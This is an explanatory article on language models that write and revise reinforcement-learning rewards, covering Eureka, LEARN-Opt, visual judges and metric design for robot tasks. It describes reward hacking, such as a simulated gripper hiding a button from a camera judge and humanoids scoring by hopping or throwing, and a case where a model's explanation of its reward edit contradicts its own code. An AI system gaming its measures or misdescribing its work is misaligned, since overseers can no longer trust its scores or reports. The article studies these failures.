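# Automated reward revision in reinforcement learning with LLM-written metrics and vision-language judges

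## What is the revision loop, and what would count as success?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

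Since 2023, several systems have used language models for this work. The language model writes a reward function, a training run uses it to produce a controller, a program or a video-reading model measures what the controller does, and the language model rewrites the reward based on the result. This cycle is the revision loop. Most of the evidence about it comes from simulated robots.

### Training an arm to press a button

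In one task from *Meta-World* (2019), a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, the arm has to press a button. At every time step, the simulator supplies 39 numbers that describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper and the button. The *policy*, a neural network, maps those numbers to an action, which consists of three numbers that move the gripper through space and one that sets the force of its fingers. Each attempt lasts 500 steps. A *rollout* is the record of an attempt, kept as simulator states, video or both.

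Before training, the policy's actions are close to random. The learning algorithm runs the policy, adds up the reward it earns (later rewards usually count for a little less), and changes the network so that actions that led to a higher total become more likely. After a million steps or so, the run ends with a trained policy.

The obvious reward for this task would be 1 when the button is down and 0 otherwise. It matches the goal exactly but is hard to learn from, because an arm that moves at random may never press the button, and then every attempt earns zero, even the near misses. Designers therefore reward partial progress, which they call reward shaping. Meta-World's own reward for the top-down version of the task gives up to 5 points a step as the closed gripper nears the button. Once the gripper is within 3 cm, the reward includes up to 5 more points as the button approaches its pressed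 height. Each such term is a *reward component*.

The shaped reward gives the algorithm partial progress to improve on, but its total no longer shows whether the button was pressed. Under the formula, a closed gripper that hovers 2 cm from the button for a whole rollout gets roughly half the maximum reward, while an arm that idles at its starting point for 400 steps, then presses the button and holds it down, gets only about a quarter.

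For this reason, Meta-World grades policies with a separate test, which typically checks whether the object has come within a small distance of its goal position. The *benchmark score* is the share of attempts that pass this test. The *reference reward* is the hand-written reward that comes with the environment.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, they used a small simulation to show that the two can differ even when nothing has gone wrong. The agent moves around a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

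They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness a learning agent accumulated under each. The simplest reward, given only for not being hungry, did very poorly. The best one penalised the agent 0.05 per step for being hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so drinking reduced the penalty for a hungry agent. Every reward that beat the best fitness-only reward penalised thirst in this way. However, only a narrow range of values worked, because rewards that gave too much weight to avoiding thirst produced agents that were seldom thirsty but did not eat often enough.

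In the notation that Ma and colleagues later gave it, slightly shortened, the general problem is

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all reward functions under consideration; for a language model, that means every reward program it could write. $A$ is the whole training procedure in a fixed environment, including the algorithm, its settings and the number of steps. It takes a reward $R$ and returns a trained policy, $A(R)$. $F$ is the fitness function, which takes that policy and returns a number for how well it does what the designer wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, since two training runs on the same reward can end differently. The expression $\arg\max$ picks out the reward for which the average is largest, and $R^*$ is any reward that attains it. For the button, $F$ might be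 the share of attempts in which the button goes down. (Singh and colleagues graded the agent's whole lifetime of learning; the robotics work grades the policy that comes out at the end.)

The reward enters this formula only through the policy it produces. So $R^*$ need not resemble $F$, and a reward that is best for one training procedure may be poor for another. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. It also follows that nobody can judge a reward with certainty from its code alone, without training a policy on it and evaluating the result.

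The field has largely developed by making that search more efficient. Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a grid of values, 54,000 of them in a second experiment. A year later Niekum, Barto and Spector, in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the programs whose agents learn well, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Other researchers improved rewards by gradient methods, or tuned the weights of terms that a person had already chosen. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the trade-off in this early work: free-form program search needed a great many training runs, while the methods that needed fewer runs required a fixed family of rewards or access to the learning algorithm's internals. Language models that write code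 then provided a new source of candidates. In 2023 Eureka kept the evolutionary loop but let a language model propose the changes, and Text2Reward, a system from the same year, revised reward code in response to people's comments. More recent work has replaced the human viewer with vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

### The stages of the loop

At the start of each round, the language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and returns several *candidate rewards*, usually as Python functions. These inputs exclude the reference reward, so the model cannot copy it.

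The next step is to screen the candidates, because training takes the most compute. *A Bird's-Eye View* uses software to check that each candidate parses, defines a function of the right form, runs for one simulation step and returns finite values. Some systems also test whether a candidate ranks stored successful rollouts above failed ones, and skip training if it does not.

The loop then trains policies on the surviving candidates, typically one per candidate, with the same algorithm and number of steps. In the evaluation stage, each candidate receives a *search score*, which is the number or ranking the loop uses to compare candidates. The selection stage keeps the best candidate or several. In the revision stage, the language model receives the kept reward and information about how its policy performed, and writes the next batch.

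*A Bird's-Eye View* follows one such round on the button task. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the screen. Each was used to train a policy for a million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm). The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The loop kept the best reward and sent the model a record of how that reward's components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a modified version. All eight rewards came from the same model and task description, so the spread from 0% to 89% suggests how much the details of a reward can affect the result. Some of the spread may be luck, since each reward had only one training run. A full search takes five rounds of eight rewards, or 40 trained policies.

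Eureka, the system in the button run, uses a *supervised* loop, meaning one that may consult the benchmark score while it searches. An *unsupervised* loop has no access to that score, which researchers use only afterwards to evaluate the search. The Reward Design Agent, introduced in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), is unsupervised and uses a vision-language model to score its policies from video. If a supervised loop ends with a high benchmark score, it has found what it searched for, whereas an unsupervised loop that does so must have had a roughly right way of judging policies.

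### When nobody can supply F

Benchmarks come with a score. A designer with a new task usually has none, and has to write one or do without. Unsupervised loops therefore replace $F$ with an estimate, $\hat{F}$ ("F-hat"), and what they return is closer to

$$\hat{R} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{tried}}} \; \hat{F}(A(R))$$

Besides the hat, two things have changed. The maximum is now taken over only the few dozen rewards the loop has tried, out of all those the model could have written. The average over chance is now taken over only a handful of rollouts, often from a single training run.

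One source of $\hat{F}$ is a *coded metric*, a program that computes a measure of behaviour from recorded states. For the button, it might return the lowest height the button reached. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, in which a language model devises such metrics from a written description of the system and the task, with no human definition of success.

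The other common source is a *visual judge*, a vision-language model that scores or describes a policy from images or video of its rollouts. It doesn't have to give a number. In *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares two policies at a time from sampled frames and picks the better one without seeing returns, success rates or learning curves. A tournament then turns these choices into a ranking, which is all that selection requires.

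Neither kind of $\hat{F}$ is what the designer has in mind, and strictly speaking the benchmark score is not either. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give the missing quantity a symbol. They define the *behavioural gap* of a reward $r$ for a task $T$ as

$$\Delta_H(r;T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d_H(\tau, T)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout of the policy trained on $r$, and $d_H(\tau,T)$ is the discrepancy, zero or more, between that rollout and the behaviour the user intended. The subscript $H$ stands for a human criterion that exists only in the user's judgment. Their search never evaluates $\Delta_H$. A video-language model describes what looks wrong in each rollout, and the search uses those descriptions in its place.

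The rule for counting successes can by itself move a benchmark score far from what anyone intended. *A Bird's-Eye View* counts a Meta-World attempt as a success if the success condition holds on at least one step. *Chunking the Critic* (2025), a paper on a learning algorithm, counts it only if the condition holds at the last step. A policy that taps a button and lets it spring back could score 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

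### Three meanings of "converged"

People who say that a revision loop has converged may mean that its search score has stopped rising. This is the easiest of the three to achieve. Many loops keep the best candidate so far, so the recorded score never falls unless the loop regrades old candidates. Success rates and judges' ratings also have an upper limit, so the recorded score must eventually level off, even if $\hat{F}$ measures nothing of interest. Published loops seldom run until this happens. Eureka and the Reward Design Agent both stop after five rounds.

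They may instead mean that the search has found a policy with a high benchmark score, or that the policy now behaves as the designer intended, which Sadikoglu and colleagues write as a small $\Delta_H$.

The button task shows how the search score can differ from actual success. Suppose a visual judge grades each policy from twenty still frames, and one candidate reward gives too much weight to closeness. Its policy learns to hold the closed gripper just above the button, hiding the button from the camera. This looks like a press in the frames, so the judge gives full marks even though the button never moved. No later candidate can beat full marks, so the search score stays flat from then on. Scoring high on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture is called *reward hacking*.

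If Meta-World's success test replaced the judge, the hovering arm would score zero and the search would continue. But suppose the next policy punches the button at full speed. The test would register a press in every attempt, and the score would reach 100% and stay there. If the designer wanted the button pressed without breaking the panel, the behaviour would still be wrong, but the search score would give no reason for another revision.

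The punching arm is invented, but Lee and colleagues report a similar real case. A simulated humanoid had to push a package gently to a target, but policies trained on Eureka's rewards got it there by throwing it.

To separate such cases, *A Bird's-Eye View* has people rate *completion*, whether the policy achieved the task, and *naturalness*, whether it did so in the way the rater expected. Of 75 video clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings. This proportion is rough because there were only two raters, both members of the research team. Their ratings of the same clips also correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). Some of the difficulty therefore lies in defining the target, since two people who watch the same press may disagree on whether it is what they wanted.

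## How does a language model revise a reward from training statistics?

A success rate alone gives a language model little information for revising a reward. If a policy presses the button in 30% of attempts, the model cannot tell from that number whether the arm fails to reach the button or reaches it and fails to push. Eureka (2023) records the value of every reward component during training and gives the model those values as text.

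### One round of Eureka

The first prompt contains a short task description and part of the environment's source code. A script cuts the code down to the section that computes the policy's observations, because that section names the variables a reward can use, such as the position and velocity of a robot's torso. The prompt also includes an instruction to write a function that returns the total reward and a dictionary that lists each component separately, because the later report depends on that dictionary.

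GPT-4 then writes 16 rewards independently from this prompt. Some crash, but probably not all 16. Even if each had an 80% chance of failing, the chance that all would fail is under 3%. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, every first round contained at least one reward that ran.

Each working reward trains one policy with PPO. Isaac Gym, a GPU-based simulator, made this fast enough for a five-round search to take less than a day on one eight-GPU machine. The policies are then ranked by a human-written task score. For a humanoid learning to run, the score is the distance it gains at each step. For two robot hands opening scissors, it is whether the blades have passed a set angle.

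The language model receives the highest-scoring reward and a report on the training run that used it. The report lists ten values, taken at regular intervals, for each reward component, the task score and the length of the attempts, along with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The method discards the other 15 rewards, and the next prompt includes nothing about why they failed or about earlier rounds.

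In the button-press round from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, the model received curves for only one of the eight rewards, the one that reached 89% success. Its revision did not take into account why another reward had 0% success.

### The rules in the revision prompt

Eureka's prompt includes instructions for interpreting the report. If the success rate stays near zero throughout, the model must rewrite the entire reward. Small adjustments would not be enough, because no part of the old function has led to the goal.

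According to the prompt, if a component's values hardly change during training, this suggests that the algorithm cannot optimise the component as written. The model may then rescale, rewrite or drop it. The reasoning is that a learning algorithm responds to differences in reward, so a term that has the same value whatever the policy does cannot guide learning.

If one reward component is far larger than the others, the language model must rescale it. Otherwise, a small gain on that component can increase the total reward more than a maximum score on a smaller one.

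In one of several real reports that Ma and colleagues printed, the reward for the running humanoid was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is torso height. The speed term rose from 1.05 to 204 over training, while the height term stayed between 3.25 and 3.31. The second and third rules both applied. The model changed the reward to $e^{v/5} + e^{h/10}$ and subtracted a penalty for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

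At the speed the policy had reached, the new formula cuts the speed term from about 204 to about 3. It also makes the height term less sensitive to torso height, but the speed term shrinks much more, so the incentive to raise the torso becomes roughly twelve times as strong relative to the incentive to go faster. The height term never changed during training, but it may not have needed repair. Its value of 3.3 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.2 metres, and the humanoid was at that height from the first checkpoint. A flat training curve can mean either that the policy already satisfies a component or that it cannot learn it.

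In a second report, the model departed from the rules. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the reward had only one component. After the first checkpoint, that component stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the average number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Taken literally, the second rule required changing or dropping the only component of a reward that was working. The model kept it and added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

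For an angular speed $\omega$ above 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(\omega-5)}$. This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold and practically zero at $\omega = 6$, so it shrinks as the spinning gets faster, contrary to the model's explanation. The score may have improved by luck, since each candidate had one training run and the loop kept the best of a batch. A higher score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model's explanation of the edit was right.

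### An illustrative report

The numbers below are invented but follow the format of a Eureka report. The reward for the button task has three components. *Reach* is $10e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the button. *Centre* is $e^{-0.1x}$, where $x$ is the gripper's sideways offset from the button. *Press* is how far the button has been pushed, as a fraction of its full travel.

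| | Start | 25% of training | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Centre | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Press | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Success rate | 0% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% |

The success rate is low but rising, so the first rule does not apply. If it had been zero throughout, the model would have had to discard all three terms and try another structure, perhaps one that first rewards touching the button and then rewards pushing it.

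The centre component is nearly constant, so the second rule applies. Its formula gives 0.98 when the gripper is 20 cm off to the side and 1.00 when it is 1 cm off, so aligning the gripper adds almost nothing to the reward. Replacing the 0.1 in the formula with 20 changes those values to 0.02 and 0.82. The model could also drop the component, since reach already rewards getting close.

The third rule applies because reach is much larger than press. An arm that hovers beside the button collects about 10.4 points a step, and fully pressing the button adds only 1 more. Removing the factor of 10 from reach, along with the repair to centre, lowers the hovering arm's reward to about 1.8 points a step, so a full press raises it by more than half instead of by a tenth.

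For these edits, the model needed the code, the training curves and a reliable success rate, but no images of the arm.

### Eureka's results, and how much the curves contributed

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 came from a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. For each task, they ran five independent searches of five rounds with 16 rewards a round, for a total of up to 400 candidates. They then used the final reward to train five new policies.

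Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed the benchmarks' hand-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the breakdown, its rewards matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins.

For the Isaac tasks, the normalised score was

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

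Each name stands for the task score of policies trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on the task score. A result of 1 means performance matched that of the human reward. Some results were extreme (one reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98), so Ma and colleagues limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

The learning algorithm's settings in this comparison had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the same score later used to evaluate it, and the main results use the best of its five searches. The experiment shows that a search with that much access to the task score could match experts in 2023, but not that GPT-4 wrote better rewards than an expert on the first try.

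To test the effect of the component report, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with only the task score over training as feedback. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with more complex bodies.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later tested 30 design choices by switching them on in three existing methods, over nine tasks with five searches each. Four choices clearly helped, including giving feedback in summarised form, but feedback on individual components was not among them. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the later tasks were mostly simple arm movements, where a newer model may be able to infer from the code which term is at fault. Component curves probably matter most when a reward has many interacting terms, but no experiment has tested this directly.

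### Naming the failure in sparse tasks

Another approach gives the model a diagnosis instead of training curves. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with a *sparse* reward, which arrives only when the agent finishes. They worked mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, an agent that sees only a 7×7 patch of its surroundings must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it must also search along a corridor.

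Inspection of rewards that a language model had written in one attempt revealed two recurring faults. The first is *reward flooding*, in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. The second is that the language model misreads the environment's interface, for example by treating the action number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. A third fault, bonuses too small to guide the agent, was rarer.

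In this loop, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, writes one reward at a time, and a policy trains on it in a 500-episode trial. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, a program warns of reward hacking. If the average shaped reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it warns that the shaping is too weak. To revise the reward, the model gets its old code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a standing list of common failures. After at most three revisions, or once a trial reaches 95% success, a fresh policy trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. The main MiniGrid experiments repeated this process with ten random seeds.

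Success on the larger DoorKey task was 2.3% with no shaping, 58.3% with a single generated reward and 97.6% after revision. On KeyCorridor the figures were 11.7%, 31.2% and 86.7%, though the last varied widely between seeds. In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room without touching lava, agents did worse with the revised reward (54.4%) than with no shaping (64.4%).

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the feedback to find out which of them mattered:

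| Information in the revision prompt | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the standing list of failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings triggered by the trial run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, revising the reward from bare numbers gave a worse result than using a single unrevised reward. Most of the recovery came from the standing list, which is the same text in every run. The warnings may also help, but ten seeds were too few to distinguish the last two rows. On DoorKey, much of the difference came from one seed, which reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them.

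One fully documented DoorKey run fits this reading. The first reward gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, so holding it for 25 steps gave as much reward as the 0.25 bonus for opening the door. Success in the trial run was 29%. The model replaced this per-step reward with one for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%, and the final version reached 99%, although that was in the longer training run. By the published thresholds, no warning should have fired at 29%, 67% or 78%, so the model would have made these repairs from the code, the two numbers and the standing list.

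If most of the benefit comes from a fixed list of advice, the model could have that list before writing its first reward. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the one-attempt condition the same advice and a complete description of the interface. Haiku's first rewards for DoorKey then reached 79.2%, and revision raised them to 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, revision lowered Haiku's average from 52.1% to 46.5%. For Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, revision raised the KeyCorridor average from 84.2% to 99.9%, but six of its ten pairs of runs were tied. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small search with the same budget and no warnings, which kept the better of two candidates and revised it twice, did at least as well as the diagnostic loop.

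The warnings can also do harm. Simulated runners such as HalfCheetah have no pass-or-fail test, so their recorded success rate was always zero while their average reward was around 2,000. The program therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the model kept removing reward terms that worked. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, policies from this loop earned an average reward of 525, compared with 882 for policies trained for the same number of episodes on the environment's ordinary reward. Replacing the rule with one based on the trend in reward stopped the false alarms but did not produce a reliable improvement.

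### Different behaviour behind the same numbers

Eureka's report averages over many simulated copies of the robot, so different behaviours can produce the same row. Suppose a reach component averages 0.5. Every arm might stop halfway to the button, or half the arms might touch it while the rest never move. The first case would require a stronger incentive close to the button, and the second would require help with certain starting positions. The report gives the model no basis for choosing between these edits. Recording the spread as well as the average would distinguish the two cases, but someone has to think of including it.

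How a humanoid moves is harder to capture. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. Ranking candidates by this reward therefore does not favor a normal walk.

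Ma and colleagues had the same problem with their running humanoid. In a separate experiment, they replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments on how the robot moved. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting policy and the best policy from the ordinary loop. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran a little slower. The ordinary loop would have ranked that policy lower because the task score was speed.

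Component curves cannot make up for a poorly designed task score, because the score determines which reward is kept and whether the model should start again. Lee and colleagues' humanoid learned from rewards selected this way, and it threw a package it was meant to push gently. In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, the robot must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The benchmark's own reward succeeded 11% of the time, and a single revision raised that to 91%. Both figures count an attempt as a success if the spout is within a short distance of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out.

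## How does a language model write the metrics, and how can a policy satisfy them wrongly?

Eureka's revisions relied on a task score that a person had written. Without one, the loop still records the total reward each policy earns, but these totals cannot rank candidates because each candidate reward uses its own scale. Doubling all the coefficients in a reward doubles the total without changing which policy is best. Adding a constant 5 points a step raises the total for a 500-step attempt by 2,500, whatever the arm does. A language model told to raise the total can therefore do so by editing the formula, with no change in the robot's behaviour.

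### Five measurements for a team of robots

Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* and design their loop to address it. In their task, three wheeled robots have to hold a triangular formation while driving to a destination past moving obstacles. The goals conflict, because a robot may have to leave the formation to avoid an obstacle, and restoring the formation takes time.

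In their loop, a language model writes the reward, and the robots train on it until the learning algorithm's loss settles. The model then receives five measurements, none of which depends on the reward's coefficients:

- the share of runs that reach the destination without a collision
- the number of hazard incidents, in which a robot comes too close to an obstacle
- the average deviation from the formation
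- the time taken
- the average acceleration

People chose all five. Hazard incidents add information that the success rate lacks, since a run counts as a success whether it misses an obstacle by a centimetre or a metre.

| Round | Success rate | Formation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (three obstacles) | 60% | 74.6 | 11.0 s |
| 1 (seven obstacles) | 50% | 56.0 | 10.9 s |
| 2 (seven obstacles) | 95% | 73.8 | 11.5 s |
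| 3 (seven obstacles) | 100% | 27.2 | 11.7 s |

After round 1, the model gave much more weight to avoiding obstacles and added a penalty for approaching them. Success rose to 95%, but the formation got worse because the model had given it too little weight. For round 3, the model raised the formation weight and rebalanced the others. The total reward would not have reliably shown whether these edits helped, since a harsher penalty can lower the total even while the robots improve.

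Each row averages only 20 runs. In a longer test of three sets of 300 runs, the final policy succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained on a reward designed by people, and finished about three seconds sooner. The results tables leave out hazard incidents, so they do not show whether near misses also fell. Yao and colleagues did not test a version in which the model saw only reward totals, so they predicted inflated coefficients but did not demonstrate them. They say Eureka judges by reward size, but Eureka ranks its candidates by a separate task score.

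### How LEARN-Opt derives a metric from text

LEARN-Opt also lets the language model choose the measurements. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Franklin Cardenoso and Wouter Caarls describe a loop that starts from a written objective, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" (the ant is a simulated four-legged robot), and a written description of the system. The description lists what each number in the robot's observations and actions stands for, how an attempt starts and what ends it. The model does not see the environment's code.

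In a first call, the language model turns the description into a map from positions in the data to names, so that later calls can identify which column holds, for example, the forward velocity. In a second call, the model uses the map to write eight candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. The system then runs the policies and saves their states and actions as tables with named columns.

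The system writes its metrics only after this. In a planning call, the language model reasons in text about what a good policy would do and proposes a measurement, such as average forward velocity. A coding call turns the proposal into a Python function, which the system tests on some of the recorded data. The next call writes a ranking function, because the measurement alone doesn't establish whether higher or lower values are better. Higher is better for speed, for example, but worse for distance from a target. The two functions together make an *analyser*.

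The system repeats this process to get three analysers. Each votes for one of the eight candidates, and the majority choice wins. If all three choose different candidates, there is no majority, and the paper gives no rule for that case. The system returns the winning reward and its measurements to the language model, which writes eight variations for the next round.

The analysers stay the same for all five rounds. This saves model calls, but a flaw in a metric persists through the whole search, even if later policies learn to exploit it.

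Cardenoso and Caarls compared the analysers' choices on 150 recorded sets of candidates with those of a measure they had written themselves. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to about three, and declined when each analyser used more metrics. One possible reason for the decline is that their measure for the ant was speed alone. An analyser that also considers smoothness might prefer a slightly slower ant, and the test would count that as a mistake even if a person watching agreed with the analyser.

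### LEARN-Opt's results

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten full searches per task with LEARN-Opt and ten with a version of Eureka that could use the human-written measures. They then trained policies on each search's final reward with four new random seeds. Both methods used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. For both methods, the table gives the best of the ten searches, with the average in brackets.

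| Task and human-written measure | Environment's own reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 (5.55) | 8.07 (5.30) |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 (3.99) | 5.42 (4.46) |
| Robot arm: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.52 (0.15) |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 (0.54) | 0.39 (0.75) |
| Pole on a cart: squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 (5.02) | 3.40 (5.59) |

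LEARN-Opt's best search beat the environment's own reward on four of the five tasks, though some of the gaps are smaller than the spread between seeds. Its average search did worse than the environment's reward on all five, as did Eureka's. These averages cover the final rewards of complete searches, so even the reward chosen from 40 candidates was usually worse than the environment's own. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result.

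That advice is hard to follow without a human-written measure. Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures to pick the best of the ten searches, based on the same four seeds whose results they report, which favours searches that happened to do well on those seeds. A user with a new task would have no such measure. The user could let the analysers choose among the ten final rewards, but Cardenoso and Caarls did not test whether the analysers would choose well.

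A further experiment kept LEARN-Opt's search and replaced its metrics with the human-written ones. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results for the humanoid and the drawer hardly changed, while those for the pole got worse and varied widely. The best ant search reached 7.49 with human-written metrics and 8.07 without them, so on that task they mainly helped by preventing bad searches.

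These tasks are also relatively easy to write metrics for. The phrase "as fast as possible" almost specifies the quantity to measure. For the pole on a cart, the system description states that upright means a pole angle of zero, which nearly reveals the human-written measure. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote the descriptions partly from the environments' source code, so the model received information from the code even though it did not need the code itself. None of the five objectives specifies a particular way of moving.

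### The request "do a backflip"

A backflip, one of the example requests in *Prompt-to-Policy*, is harder to reduce to a number. *Prompt-to-Policy* is an open-source system released in 2026 and developed by the South Korean games company Krafton's AI group, Krafton AI, with its robotics subsidiary, Ludo Robotics. The example command uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six powered joints that moves in a vertical plane. It allows a million training steps and at most five rounds, and sets a pass mark of 0.7.

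The request goes first to a stage called the intent elicitor. At three words long, it leaves out details such as whether the cheetah has to leave the ground, how far it should turn and how it should land. The README names this stage but does not explain how it fills in such details.

Two separate components then write the code for the reward and the coded metric, so raising the coefficients in the reward does not raise the grade. After a code review, the system trains policies with PPO, using several random seeds and several sets of learning settings. Using multiple seeds makes it less likely that one unlucky run will make a good reward look bad.

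The coded metric then scores each policy from its recorded states, while a visual judge scores it from video. A synthesizer combines the two verdicts. The search ends if the policy passes. Otherwise, a revision component diagnoses the failure, rewrites the reward and may change the learning settings. If it changes both and the score improves in the next round, it is unclear which change helped. The README does not mention a step that revises the coded metric after a failure.

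The Prompt-to-Policy README includes a gallery of learned behaviours and a command for running a set of test requests, but it reports no success rates, comparisons with other methods or tests with a stage removed. It is evidence of how people now build these systems, but it doesn't show how often a request such as "do a backflip" produces a backflip.

### A backflip metric, worked through

The metric below is an invented illustration and does not come from Prompt-to-Policy. Let $\phi_t$ be the cheetah's pitch at step $t$, in degrees. Backward rotation increases it, and each full turn adds 360. The simplest metric is the furthest the cheetah has turned backwards from its starting position:

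$$M = \max_t \phi_t - \phi_0$$

A policy passes if $M$ is at least 360. Every real backflip passes, but so does a cheetah that tips onto its back and rolls over along the floor. A roll needs no jump, so the learning algorithm may well find it first.

Small differences in the code can make the metric worse. If the program adds up the size of every change in pitch and ignores direction, a cheetah that rocks between 15° forward and 15° back accumulates 60° per cycle and passes after six cycles without turning over. If the simulator reports angles only between −180° and 180°, and the program subtracts the first angle from the last, the metric records zero for a complete backflip because the angle returns to where it started. The loop then discards the correct behaviour.

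Once the rotation is measured properly, a designer can add conditions for height and landing. Each row in the table keeps all the conditions from the rows above it.

| Condition added | A wrong behaviour that still passes |
|---|---|
| The cheetah turns backwards by at least 360° | It rolls over along the floor |
| Its torso rises half a metre above standing height | It hops, lands, and then rolls over along the floor |
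| The full turn happens between take-off and the next contact with the ground | It turns one and a half times and lands on its back |
| It is upright at the end of the attempt | It lands on its back, then rolls onto its feet |
| Its feet touch down first, and it stays upright for a second | It thrashes its limbs in the air and lands hard enough to break a real robot |

Each repair is easy to write once someone has seen the wrong behaviour, but a language model that writes the metric in advance has to predict that behaviour. Some conditions also need information that the records may lack. HalfCheetah's standard observations do not include foot contacts, so the program would have to obtain them from the simulator or infer them from the torso's height and the joint angles.

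Another drawback of a strict pass-or-fail test is that early policies all score zero, so the loop cannot rank them. The metric may therefore give partial credit, for example 0.4 for the rotation, 0.3 for the height and 0.3 for the landing. A cheetah that flips high in the air but lands on its head then scores 0.7. That is the pass mark in Prompt-to-Policy's example command, so the search would stop with this policy if the metric alone decided the result.

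### Metrics written by people

Human-written measures can have the same gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* summarises HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking as a product of terms for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little control effort. A humanoid can score well on all of these by walking normally, but it can also do so by hopping along facing backwards, because none of the terms measures which way the body faces or whether the legs alternate.

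This helps explain why raters found all nine high-scoring walking and crawling policies unnatural. Of 73 naturalness ratings on the two HumanoidBench tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence.

The two hand-scripted policies receive comparable rewards, which shows that the formula itself rewards the wrong behaviour and that a better learning algorithm would not remove the problem. The learned policies alone would not prove this, because training can produce odd movements for reasons unrelated to the reward.

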